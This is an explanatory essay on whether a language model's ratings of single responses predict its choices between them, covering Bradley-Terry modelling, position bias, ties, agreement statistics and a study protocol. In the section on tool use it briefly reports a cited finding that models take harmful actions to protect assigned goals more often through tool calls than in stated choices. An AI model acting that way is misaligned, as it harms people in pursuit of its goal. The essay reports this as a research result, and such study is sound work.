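# Do a language model's ratings of single responses predict its choices between them?

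## Ratings of single responses and choices between responses

Developers and researchers ask language models to assess text, either by scoring one response on its own or by picking between two responses to the same prompt. People often treat the two results as interchangeable. Much current practice relies on the assumption that if a model scores one response 6 and another 5, it would pick the first over the second.

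A language model's ratings of single responses do not always predict its choices between them. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave the chat model GLM-4.7 an account of a troubled personal situation and showed it five possible responses, one at a time. The model rated how similar each response was to its own thoughts, using one of six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". A suggestion to "focus on personal growth and building a support network" scored highest, with an average of 4.5 out of 6. The researchers then showed the model the same responses in pairs and asked which was closer to what it would do or endorse. The model chose a different response over the suggestion about personal growth, whichever order the two appeared in.

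One case cannot show how often a model chooses the response it rated higher. Published rates of conflict between ratings and choices range widely, from 23% of pairs for one model in *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) to 59% for an older model in *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023). These figures mean little until we know what the model rated, what it chose, and how close a match to expect.

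### The measurements

A *standalone rating* is a score the model gives to one response with no alternative in view. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) distinguishes ratings that a model gives in separate, independent prompts from ratings that it gives one after another while its earlier scores stay in the prompt. The second kind are not standalone, because the earlier scores can influence each new one even though the model still rates one item at a time. A *joint rating* is a score the model gives to each of several responses shown together. It has the same form as a standalone rating, one number per response, but the model could see the other responses when it gave the score.

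A *pairwise choice* is the model's selection of one of two responses shown together, sometimes with a tie allowed. A *judge* is a model that rates responses or chooses between them, whether the responses are its own or another model's. The *rating gap* is the standalone rating of one response minus that of the other. Ratings of 6 and 5 give a gap of 1. Two ratings of 5 give a gap of 0, which doesn't predict which response the judge will choose.

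Choosing between two responses is harder when there is a *value conflict*, meaning that each response does better on a different value, so choosing either one gives something up. For example, if someone asks for an opinion on a first novel that is not very good, a frank reply is more honest but an encouraging one is kinder. There is no such conflict when the only difference is that one reply gets a date right and the other gets it wrong, because choosing the correct reply doesn't sacrifice another value.

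### What a rating or a choice is about

Ratings measure different things. Some measure quality by a stated criterion. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had judges score from 1 to 7 how well a response obeyed formatting instructions, such as a fixed number of paragraphs and a list of keywords. Others measure moral acceptability. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven models rated situations one by one on a scale from 1, a clear moral violation, to 7, entirely acceptable or praiseworthy. The scale that GLM-4.7 used, from "not like me at all" upwards, measures the model's own liking or endorsement. The same text can score very differently on these scales. For example, a clear guide to cheating in an exam might get a 7 for clarity and a 2 for acceptability.

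Choices vary just as much as ratings. The judges in the formatting study also named the response that followed the instructions better or declared a tie. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) instead gives the model a moral dilemma with two possible actions and tells it to "choose the one action you would take". A model that writes a reply has also, in a sense, chosen it over everything else it could have written, even without a list of options.

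A rating that predicts a model's verdicts as a judge may be a poor guide to its other choices, such as what it does with tools. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), the same conflict between a goal and a harm produced harmful actions more often when the model made a tool call, which issues a command to software, than when it stated a choice between two options. The paper also cites earlier findings that models' forced-choice value judgements can differ substantially from the answers they generate freely.

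Differences in wording may also explain some of the mismatch in the GLM-4.7 case. Chetvergov and colleagues asked about similarity to the model's "own thoughts" for the rating and about what the model "would do or endorse" for the choice. These questions are similar, but a person could answer them differently without being inconsistent. The formatting study has less of this problem because both of its prompts ask about adherence to the same instructions.

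### From a rating gap to a probability

If ratings and choices reflect the same underlying scores, the higher-rated response should win more often. The usual starting point for predicting how much more often is the *random utility model*, which economists use for consumer choice. Each option has a fixed score, random noise is added, and the option with the higher total wins. An option with a slightly higher score therefore wins slightly more than half the time, and one with a much higher score nearly always wins.

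The exact frequencies depend on the noise. Take the rating times some constant as the fixed score. Response A wins if its score plus its noise exceeds B's score plus B's noise, which is the same as saying that B's noise minus A's noise is smaller than the difference in scores. If both noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the probability has a simple formula:

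P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × rating gap))

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) derives it and notes that it is also used to fine-tune language models such as ChatGPT on human feedback. Replacing the Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise gives Thurstone's model, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains. The two models behave similarly in practice.

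The slope determines how much a one-point difference in ratings affects the predicted choice probability. It is needed because the units of a rating scale are arbitrary. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) points out that multiplying every score by ten keeps the ordering the same but changes the probabilities that the formula predicts without a slope. Adjusting the slope offsets this change. For example, a slope of 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 is equivalent to a slope of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 100, since six points on the first scale cover the same range as a hundred on the second.

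With a slope of 0.5 and a gap of 1, the higher-rated response wins about 62% of the time, since 1/(1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62.

| Rating gap | Higher-rated response wins (slope 0.5) | Lower-rated response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no higher-rated response) | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 6 | 95% | 5% |

In this example, the link between ratings and choices holds exactly by construction, but when two responses are rated one point apart, the lower-rated one is still chosen 38 times in 100. A single reversal like GLM-4.7's is therefore weak evidence that ratings don't predict choices. A slope near zero, where large rating gaps predict choices no better than small ones, would be stronger evidence, as would a negative slope.

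The noise may be real variation, with the model picking A in 62 of 100 repetitions of the same comparison, or it may be everything about a pair that the ratings miss. In the second case, the 62% is a share of different pairs that all have a rating gap of 1, and the model could choose the same way every time it saw a given pair. This reading fits Chetvergov and colleagues' experiment better, because they ran their models at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the output. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* makes a related point, that the same formula follows whether the randomness is in the annotators' scores or in the comparison itself. GLM-4.7 picked the same winner in both orders, which is better explained by a stable preference that the ratings missed than by a random choice.

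*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) amends the Bradley-Terry formula for language models. It assumes that the model picks either response with equal probability on some fraction of comparisons and follows Bradley-Terry on the rest. If that fraction is a fifth, the favored response's chance of winning cannot exceed 90%, however large the gap between the two responses. The paper also drops the assumption that all choices follow one ordering, which matters when a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

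### Acceptability and priority

A language model can rate two responses accurately without its ratings predicting which one it will choose. Tripathi and colleagues built pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction, which they checked with a program, and which differed only in an irrelevant feature such as a more assertive tone. The two responses in each pair therefore deserved equal scores, and the four judges gave equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. When the same judges compared the responses directly and were allowed to call a tie, they did so in only 2% to 7% of cases.

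A further difficulty with moral ratings is that an acceptability score measures whether someone may do something, which doesn't determine which of two things they should do when only one is possible. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), language-model agents discuss a parent forced to choose one child over another and converge on an acceptability score of 5, citing duress, coercion and the intention to minimise harm. Those reasons hold whichever child the parent picks, so the score applies equally to both options, and making it more precise would not rank them.

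A finer scale would sometimes separate responses that a coarse one rates the same. But a slightly more acceptable response can also be much less useful, and the choice may depend on usefulness. This is normal in a value conflict, where each response can earn a high rating for its own merits, while the choice depends on how the model weighs those merits against each other. Rating responses one at a time doesn't measure that weighing. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) measures it directly. For every dilemma in which two given values both appear, it records which one the model favours. The first value's winning rate over the second is the share of these dilemmas in which the model favours the first, and it can be high or low even when both values are rated highly.

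A model may also have no priority between the options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing a side. When it asked models to state their preferences, these neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of responses, depending on the model. "Depends" is a sensible answer to a hard moral case, but it does not rank the options, and a prompt that forbids it will produce a ranking anyway. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) shows how unstable such a ranking can be. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave competing answers average scores only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on a 10-point scale, but still picked winners when made to compare them. On many questions with tiny score gaps, the winner changed from one run to the next. When a rating disagrees with a forced choice of this kind, the choice may well be less trustworthy.

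### Where ratings stand in for choices

Ratings are appealing partly because they cost less than comparisons. Five responses need five ratings, but they form ten pairs, and showing each pair in both orders takes twenty prompts. With 64 responses, there are 64 ratings to collect but 2,016 pairs to compare. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons.

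Evaluators often compare models by scoring each model's response alone and naming the one with the higher score the winner. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) does this with a scale from 1 to 5. Winners chosen this way matched human labels 80% of the time on average with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as judges, and 68% with eleven open models. This agreement with human labels doesn't show whether a judge would have picked the same winner if shown both responses.

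Whether annotators rate answers singly or compare them directly can change the result of an evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, and used each to select the best of 64 drafts from the same small language model. They then measured how often the selected drafts beat a reference system's answers. When human annotators compared answers directly, the scoring model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over unselected drafts, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When annotators scored answers one at a time, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, so the clear advantage of training on choices disappeared. The models date from 2023, but the problem is not limited to weak models, because the human annotators showed it too.

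Using ratings to pick the best of several drafts is demanding, because only the differences between drafts for the same prompt matter. A judge may separate good answers from bad ones across a thousand prompts and still fail to separate four decent drafts of one email. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) warns of this problem. Its standalone prompt asks for a single number from 0 to 100 that covers helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness together, so two drafts with opposite strengths can easily get the same score.

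Ties are especially harmful in training feedback, where a developer wants to reward the better of two outputs. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges scored individual descriptions of a landing craft's progress and also compared them. Both judges were more accurate when comparing. The stronger judge gave so many scores of 0 or 9 that half of the pairs it was meant to order were tied, while its rankings tied in under 3% of cases. Not every rating is a substitute for a choice, however. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judges mark a single student's solution against a rubric, and the purpose is to get the score itself.

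Researchers who describe a model's values must also decide whether to ask for ratings or choices. Early work gave models questionnaires with rating scales, and the answers shifted with the language of the prompt and the order of the questions. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), later studies moved to forced pairwise choices because these don't require a model to use an absolute scale consistently, and some then fitted a utility score to every outcome. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found a similar advantage for rankings when judges assessed how strongly texts express a value. Rankings put 84% of text pairs in the same order as human labels did, compared with 77% for direct ratings.

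A profile based on a model's ratings may measure something different from one based on its choices, even if both are reliable. Chetvergov and colleagues summarised GLM-4.7's responses using the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Stimulation and benevolence ranked highest in its ratings of single responses, while self-direction and benevolence ranked highest in its choices. They therefore treat a high rating as evidence that the model endorsed a response in isolation, but not that it will choose that response over a competing one.

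## Designing a study that collects both from the same model

The rating and choice measurements should differ only in whether the model sees one response or two. If the question, the text or the settings also differ, any of them could cause a disagreement that looks like a difference between rating and choosing.

### The same question in both formats

"How helpful is this reply?" and "Which reply would you send?" are different questions, since a very helpful reply may be too long or too blunt to send. The simplest fix is to use the same adjective in both questions, as in "How helpful is this reply?" and "Which reply is more helpful?" A study about sending could use "How suitable is this reply to send?" and "Which reply is more suitable to send?"

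Levy, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for What Was Never Requested*, show how much the criterion matters. They studied AI agents that look up information the user never asked for, and gave two human raters pairs of questions that such an agent might ask next. For 88% of the questions, the raters agreed on whether the question reached a need that the task had not stated. They agreed on which question was the better move in only 68% of the 56 pairs that both decided. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.76 for the first judgement and 0.24 for the second.

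The format changed along with the criterion here, because the first judgement was a yes or no about one candidate and the second was a choice between two. Levy and colleagues also had two language models compare candidates on both criteria in the same forced-choice format, and the criterion still made a large difference. Over 280 matched pairs, the models' agreement was 0.88 on which candidate went further beyond what the user had stated and 0.56 on which was the better next question.

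These figures measure agreement between raters, and two people are too few to represent people in general. They still suggest that a study could find weak prediction just because it asked for ratings on a clear criterion and choices on a vague one. A researcher interested in both criteria can collect ratings and choices on each. If helpfulness ratings predict which reply the model calls more helpful but not which one it would send, the difference in criteria is probably the cause.

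### The model, the prompts and the texts

Each standalone rating needs a new conversation that contains the user's request, one response and the scale. Researchers can use joint ratings separately to test whether seeing the alternative changes the judgement.

The response texts must be identical in both formats, so it is best to generate them once and save them. A comparison prompt is nearly twice as long as a rating prompt, so software that trims long prompts could cut a response in the comparison but leave it whole in the rating. Any trimming should happen before judging starts. *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), in which 20 models judged one another's advice on 100 interpersonal dilemmas, trimmed responses before judging.

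The route used to reach the model can also affect its answers. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, such as candour against care, and asked for a single letter in reply. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 first through a command-line client and then directly through the developer interface (API). Between the two, the share of calls in which it picked a given option moved by 31 percentage points on average, and its favoured option changed in 4 of the 18 dilemmas. It also refused to give a single letter in 74 of 720 calls through the API, but never through the client. A study that collected ratings through one route and choices through the other could mistake an effect of the route for a difference between rating and choosing.

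Labels should reveal nothing about a response's quality or origin. "Response A" and "Response B" are fine, but "baseline" or the name of the model that wrote the response could influence the judgement. Letters still cause a smaller problem, because if A always comes first, a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first response. Repeating some comparisons with the first response labelled B and the second labelled A distinguishes the two preferences.

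### Presentation order

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. Zhao and colleagues showed their judges every pair in both orders. On average, a judge preferred the same response both times in only 49% of cases, picked the first slot both times in 30%, and picked the second slot both times in 21%. The direction of the bias depended on the model. GPT-4o picked the first slot both times in 48% of cases and the second in 2%, while Qwen1.5-72B picked the second slot both times in 73% and the first in under 1%. These models are from 2024, but a standard correction for a "first-slot advantage" would not work when the bias varies this much between models.

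The usual remedy for position bias is to show each pair in both orders and average the results. This works when the model chooses mostly by content and only slightly favors one position. Suppose it picks a response in 90% of calls when that response comes first and in 70% when it comes second. The average, 80%, is a fair summary of its preference.

Averaging over the two orders fails when the model always picks the same slot. Each response then wins every call in one order and loses every call in the other, so its average win rate is 50%, the same as it would be for a model with no preference at all.

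Won and colleagues call this *position lock* and found it in real data. In a dilemma about fairness, Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 calls with the options in one order and all 20 with the order reversed, so it chose each option exactly 50% of the time. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, picking the same option in 93% of calls.

To detect position lock, the researchers counted the dilemmas in which a model's most common letter was the same in both orders. The count was 18 out of 18 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 11 for Opus 4.8, 9 for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for GPT-5.5. Some of these matches could be luck. If a model answers at random 20 times in each order, A and B each have a 0.412 probability of winning a majority in a given order, and the rest are even splits. The same letter would therefore win in both orders with probability 2 × 0.412² ≈ 0.34, or in about 6 of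 18 dilemmas. Opus 4.8's count is probably too high to be luck, but Claude Sonnet 5's could be.

Position lock, where a model keeps choosing the same slot regardless of which response is in it, can make good ratings look useless. Two responses rated four points apart might still split the choices evenly when their order is swapped, because the choices don't reflect which response the model prefers. Position lock matters less when the ratings are equal, since a model with no preference still has to choose and may default to one slot.

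Opus 4.8 was position-locked on 11 dilemmas through the client, 7 through the API and 4 with reasoning enabled. The later Claude Opus 5 was locked on at most 1 of 18 in English at any reasoning setting, but on 3 of 18 in a separate Korean run. A current model may therefore have very little position lock, but a researcher has to check for it in the setup the study will use.

### Ties, scales and reasoning

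If ties are allowed, the model can declare one when it has rated two responses equally. Without that option, it must pick a winner even when it gave both responses a 5, and the pair counts as a failure under strict agreement. A forced choice is more realistic when someone has to act, for instance when only one reply can be sent. Zhao and colleagues tried both versions and found that the tie option made little difference to how stable the verdicts were, so they left it out to make judges choose one response.

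Their pilot used only three responses to one dilemma, one of them deliberately generic. At temperature zero, judges were consistent across orders about 80% of the time on the four-point preference scale later used in the main study. In the main study, that figure fell to 49%. A pilot on easy pairs can therefore greatly overestimate consistency.

A model may rarely call a tie even when the prompt allows one, as Tripathi and colleagues found with their judges. Collecting choices with and without a tie option, in separate calls, shows how often the model picks a winner only because the prompt doesn't allow a tie.

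Refusals need their own category, separate from ties and choices. Won and colleagues' software at first accepted any A or B that appeared in a reply. In one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 replies were refusals or hedges such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", and the software had extracted a letter from them. The researchers could find the error because they had stored the full replies, and they then counted only replies that began with A or B.

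The best evidence on the length of the rating scale is about agreement with people. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and 12 people rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between the models' average and the people's average, where 1 is perfect, was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. For answers to open-ended questions, however, agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the study compared ranges of numbers rather than how many different scores were available.

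Li and colleagues didn't collect choices between responses, so their results can't show which scale best predicts choices. A scale of 0–5 with decimals is a sensible default, since whole numbers would allow only six scores and produce many ties. Averaging over the probabilities the model gives each score is another way to separate close responses. The scale should stay fixed once collection starts. When the same model scored the same open-ended answers on all three scales, its rescaled scores agreed at only 0.74 on average, compared with 0.95 for judgements of toxicity.

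The last choice of format is whether the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning has to come first to affect the answer, but evidence that it makes verdicts more reliable is mixed. Won and colleagues found less position lock when they enabled reasoning, while *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that verdicts were generally less consistent with step-by-step instructions than with the standard prompt.

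It is defensible to run the model with reasoning on or off, as long as ratings and choices use the same setting. Turning reasoning on doesn't guarantee that the model will reason. Even at the maximum setting, Opus 4.8 reasoned in only 127 of 720 calls, so a study should record whether the model reasoned in each call.

### How many repetitions

Models can answer the same prompt differently across calls, and *The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how often this happens. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged pairs of answers to 29 questions in ten categories, including writing, coding, maths and ethics. One answer in each pair came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, with the order randomised, and rated every answer 50 times from 1 to 10. The temperature was 1, the default setting, and the experiment took 8,700 calls.

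A question's *flip rate* is the share of its 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The medians were lower, at 4% and 6%, and 8 to 10 questions per judge never flipped. But for each judge, 8 of the 29 questions had flip rates above 20%. The highest was 56%, which could exceed 50% because a tie counted as a third outcome.

The judges' average rating gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points were smaller than the standard deviation of repeated ratings of the same answer, about 0.6 points. With only one rating per answer, a judge could easily put two answers with a gap that small in the wrong order. Neither judge scored one model's answers significantly higher overall.

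Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. The paper attributes the remaining flips to small variations in how the provider runs the model. If the order of the answers still changed between calls, position bias could also explain some of these flips.

Rewording the prompt had a larger effect. The paper tested a second prompt with the same meaning on ten questions, and the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. More repetitions of one prompt only measure the response to that wording more precisely. The two judges also disagreed on 7 of the 29 questions.

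GPT-4o-mini favoured answer A on 21 of 29 questions, which the paper reports as a bias towards the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had also written every answer A, so it may have been favouring its own answers, as the paper acknowledges.

To find out how many repetitions are enough, the study drew smaller samples from the 50 verdicts and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took three verdicts, and reaching 95% took 11. These are averages over very different questions. For the 14 steadiest questions, three verdicts were enough for 95%. The other 15 questions needed 15 verdicts to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

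The figure of 11 may not generalize, because both judges are small models from one company and the answers were deliberately close in quality, averaging more than 9 out of 10. Newer models can be much steadier. The results in Won and colleagues imply that GPT-5.5 departed from its usual option in only about 3% of calls, and GPT-5.4 in about 11%. Their dilemmas offered clearly different options, though, so the task may explain part of the improvement. The uneven pattern, in which most pairs are stable and a minority are not, probably does generalize.

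A study of prediction can also use fewer repetitions per pair, because it estimates a relationship across many pairs and doesn't need every verdict to be right. Extra model calls are usually more useful on new pairs than on repeats. With 200 unrelated pairs, an agreement rate of 75% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and repeating the same pairs hardly reduces it.

### A protocol for 200 pairs

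This protocol is for one model and 200 pairs. No response appears in more than one pair, so there are 400 responses to rate.

1. Write a rating question and a choice question that use the same criterion. Fix the model version, access route, system prompt, temperature and reasoning setting for both.
2. Run a pilot on 20 extra pairs that are as close in quality as the main ones. Rate each response ten times and compare each pair ten times in each order. Use the results to correct the prompts and the software that reads the replies, and raise the number of repetitions if verdicts flip often.
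3. Rate each of the 400 responses five times from 0 to 5, with decimals allowed and a new conversation for every call.
4. Compare each pair five times in each order, with ties allowed.
5. Do the same again with ties forbidden.
6. Pick 40 pairs at random and repeat steps 3 and 4 with a second wording of both questions.

| Step | Calculation | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | (40 responses × 10) + (20 pairs × 2 orders × 10) | 800 |
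| Standalone ratings | 400 responses × 5 | 2,000 |
| Choices with ties allowed | 200 pairs × 2 orders × 5 | 2,000 |
| Forced choices | 200 pairs × 2 orders × 5 | 2,000 |
| Second wording | (80 responses × 5) + (40 pairs × 2 orders × 5) | 800 |
| **Total** | | **7,600** |

The study runs the calls for steps 3 to 5 in one shuffled sequence, so that a change to the model partway through affects ratings and choices alike. It saves every reply in full, along with the order of the responses.

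To check for position lock, the study can flag each pair for which the model gave the same letter in at least nine of its ten forced choices. A model that answered at random would meet this threshold for about 2% of pairs, or 4 in 200. The study should report how many pairs were locked and give the main results with and without them, since excluding them leaves a sample that is no longer random.

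A study with a smaller budget can cut the repetitions in steps 3 to 5 from five to three while keeping both orders, which reduces the calls in those steps from 6,000 to 3,600. Each pair then has six forced choices, and the lock check should flag pairs with the same letter in all six. Random answers would trigger this flag for about 3% of pairs.

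## Calculating whether the ratings predict the choices

Each pair has several ratings of each response and several choices between the two. The researcher reduces the ratings to one verdict and the choices to another. For the ratings, the response with the higher average wins, and equal averages are a tie. For the choices, the verdict is usually the answer the model gave most often.

Average ratings are rarely exactly equal, so the researcher also has to decide how small a gap counts as a tie. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) describes a procedure for automatically choosing the cut-off that best matches the reference verdicts. Testing the ratings on the same pairs would overstate how well they predict the choices, so the cut-off should come from other pairs, such as those in the pilot.

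Take a constructed set of 100 pairs, in which the ratings favour one response in 60 pairs and tie in 40.

| Ratings | Choice | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Favour one response | Same response | 42 |
| Favour one response | Other response | 12 |
| Favour one response | Tie | 6 |
| Tie | Either response | 34 |
| Tie | Tie | 6 |

Depending on the measure, the ratings match the choices in 48%, 67% or 78% of cases.

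### Agreement and ties

*Strict agreement* is the share of all pairs for which the ratings and the choice have the same result (first, second or tie). Here it is (42 + 6)/100, or 48%. This measure is useful if the study needs to predict ties as well as preferences. But the ratings tie in 40 pairs and the choices in only 12, so at least 28 pairs must mismatch. Strict agreement therefore couldn't exceed 72% in this set, even if the ratings ordered every other pair correctly.

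*Directional agreement* is how often ratings and choices favour the same response, leaving out every pair in which either verdict is a tie. The choice goes to the higher-rated response in 42 of the remaining 54 pairs, or 78%. Strict and directional agreement can differ a lot on real data. *MindTailor* (2026), which tests a system for emotional support, had GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge the same pairs of replies. The two judges had 66% strict agreement with each other and 82% directional agreement.

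The weakness of directional agreement is that it ignores ties. Deutsch and colleagues give an example with six translations, four of which people scored equally. A metric that gives those four equal scores but swaps the other two gets 1 of the 15 possible pairs wrong. A metric that gives all six different scores gets the 6 tied pairs wrong and the other 9 right. Yet directional agreement is 8/9 for the first metric and 9/9 for the second. Similarly, a judge that gave nearly every response a 5 could reach 100% on the few pairs whose ratings differed. A study that reports directional agreement should therefore also report how many pairs it left out.

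Someone who uses ratings to pick a response still has to pick one when two responses are tied, and a random pick will match the model's choice half the time. Counting each rating tie as half a success gives 42 + 34/2 = 59 successes. The model chose a response in 88 pairs, so agreement is 59/88, or 67%. This is the best estimate of how often picking by rating would give the response the model would choose.

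It also helps to check whether tied ratings predict a tied choice. In this set, the model calls a tie in only 6 of the 40 pairs with equal ratings, or 15%, compared with 12% of all pairs. Equal ratings are therefore a poor predictor of a tied choice.

Some studies instead report Kendall's τ, which subtracts the number of opposing pairs from the number of agreeing pairs and divides by a total. Its variants differ in how they treat ties. For these 100 pairs, τ is 30/54 = 0.56 if the total excludes all ties, 30/88 = 0.34 if it includes pairs where only the ratings tie, and 30/100 = 0.30 if it includes all pairs. One variant that Deutsch and colleagues list also subtracts the pairs where only the ratings tie, counting them as errors, which gives (42 − 12 − 34)/88, or −0.05. A τ value is hard to interpret unless the study names the variant.

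### Agreement beyond chance

Unrelated verdicts still match sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the verdicts would match if ratings and choices were unrelated but each kept its own mix of first, second and tie. Suppose each format favours the first response as often as the second. The ratings then favour each response in 30% of pairs and tie in 40%, while the choices favour each in 44% and tie in 12%. Chance agreement is (0.30 × 0.44) + (0.30 × 0.44) + (0.40 × 0.12) = 31.2%. With observed agreement of 48%, kappa is (0.48 − 0.312)/(1 − 0.312), or 0.24.

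Ordinary kappa penalizes a mismatch between a tie and a win as much as a complete reversal. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) also reports weighted kappa, which is used for ordered verdicts. If a tie counts as halfway between a win for one response and a win for the other, a mismatch involving one tie gets half credit. Weighted kappa for the constructed set is 0.33.

Kappa can be misleading when most verdicts are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators gave the same score for one quality of legal summaries in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point. Kappa was still −0.11, because nearly all the scores fell in one category and the agreement expected by chance was very high. The paper's preferred statistic is Gwet's AC2, which is designed for such cases.

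The way a researcher labels the responses can create the same problem. In the 54 pairs where both formats favour a response, 78% agreement gives a kappa of 0.56 if each response is equally likely to be labelled "first". If one system's responses are always "first", and both ratings and choices favour that system in 85% of pairs, chance agreement rises to 74.5% and the same 78% gives a kappa of only 0.13. Assigning the labels at random avoids this problem.

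Chance agreement doesn't always fully explain a large difference between raw agreement and kappa. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared the choices of 21 judges with human labels. On the MT-Bench test set, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9% but a kappa of 0.51. They describe the human labels as balanced between the two responses and ties, which would make chance agreement about 33% and kappa about 0.77. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% leaves out pairs that people labeled as ties. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred response, the same judge had a raw agreement of 95.6% and a kappa of 0.90, about what correcting for chance alone would give.

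### Regression of choice on rating gap

Agreement measures treat a one-point gap between two ratings the same as a four-point gap, whereas a logistic regression uses the size of the gap. It fits the Bradley-Terry formula by finding the slope that makes the observed choices most probable. The slope shows how quickly the choices become more predictable as the gap grows.

Suppose 34 of the 54 decided pairs with unequal ratings in the constructed set have a rating gap of 1 and the other 20 have a gap of 2. The model chooses the higher-rated response in 24 of the 34 one-point pairs (71%) and 18 of the 20 two-point pairs (90%). The best-fitting slope is about 1.0, which predicts 73% and 88%. With so few pairs, the slope's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.5. The 34 decided choices with equal ratings don't affect the slope, because the formula predicts 50% for them whatever the slope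 is.

The slope is useful for comparing studies because directional agreement depends on which pairs a researcher picks. With a slope of 1, pairs one point apart would give about 73% agreement, and pairs three points apart would give 95%. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the distance between responses also affects other measures of judge consistency, and that the close pairs that dominate those measures often matter least for recovering the overall ranking. A study should therefore report agreement for each size of rating gap as well as overall. This would also show whether a single slope fits, since moving from 3 to 4 on a scale might not have the same effect as moving from 6 to 7.

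The regression can also separate the effect of the ratings from position bias:

log-odds of choosing the first response = position effect + slope × (rating of first − rating of second)

With a position effect of 0.5 and a slope of 1, the model chooses the first of two equally rated responses 62% of the time. If the second response scores one point higher, the model still chooses the first 38% of the time, compared with 27% if there were no position effect. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (2026) includes a position effect in its study of how a language model chooses between simulated ways of running an emergency department. It compares the resulting predictions with those from presentation order alone, which is a sensible minimum test.

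A positive slope shows that the ratings carry information about the choices, but something simpler might predict them just as well. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5 rated how winning or losing various sums would feel, then chose between gambles and sure amounts. The researchers predicted the choices from each model's own ratings and, separately, from the sums of money. GPT-5-nano's ratings never predicted its choices better than the best money-based model did. Kimi K2.5's ratings did better only when the prompt included its earlier answers, and that advantage disappeared when the researchers fitted the money-based model separately to each simulated participant. For text responses, length is an obvious alternative predictor. Any predictor will fit the pairs used to estimate it somewhat better than unseen pairs.

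### An early result and its ties

Bansal and colleagues made one of the first large comparisons of ratings and choices. They had Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, write five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated every response alone from 1 to 7 and also compared the responses in pairs. The researchers had both ratings and comparisons for about 42,000 pairs. They also collected human ratings and choices for 500 pairs.

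GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts, as percentages of all its pairs, were:

| Ratings | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 | Choice: equal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour response 1 | 7.4 | 4.5 | 9.7 | 21.6 |
| Favour response 2 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 21.0 |
| Equal | 14.7 | 15.0 | 27.7 | 57.4 |
| Total | 26.5 | 26.4 | 47.1 | 100 |

The human verdicts were:

| Ratings | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 | Choice: equal | Total |
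|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour response 1 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 29.1 |
| Favour response 2 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 9.3 | 30.0 |
| Equal | 12.4 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 40.8 |
| Total | 32.0 | 37.1 | 30.9 | 100 |

Disagreement was therefore 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 59.4% for people. The paper's introduction swaps these figures, but the tables and an appendix support 58% for the model.

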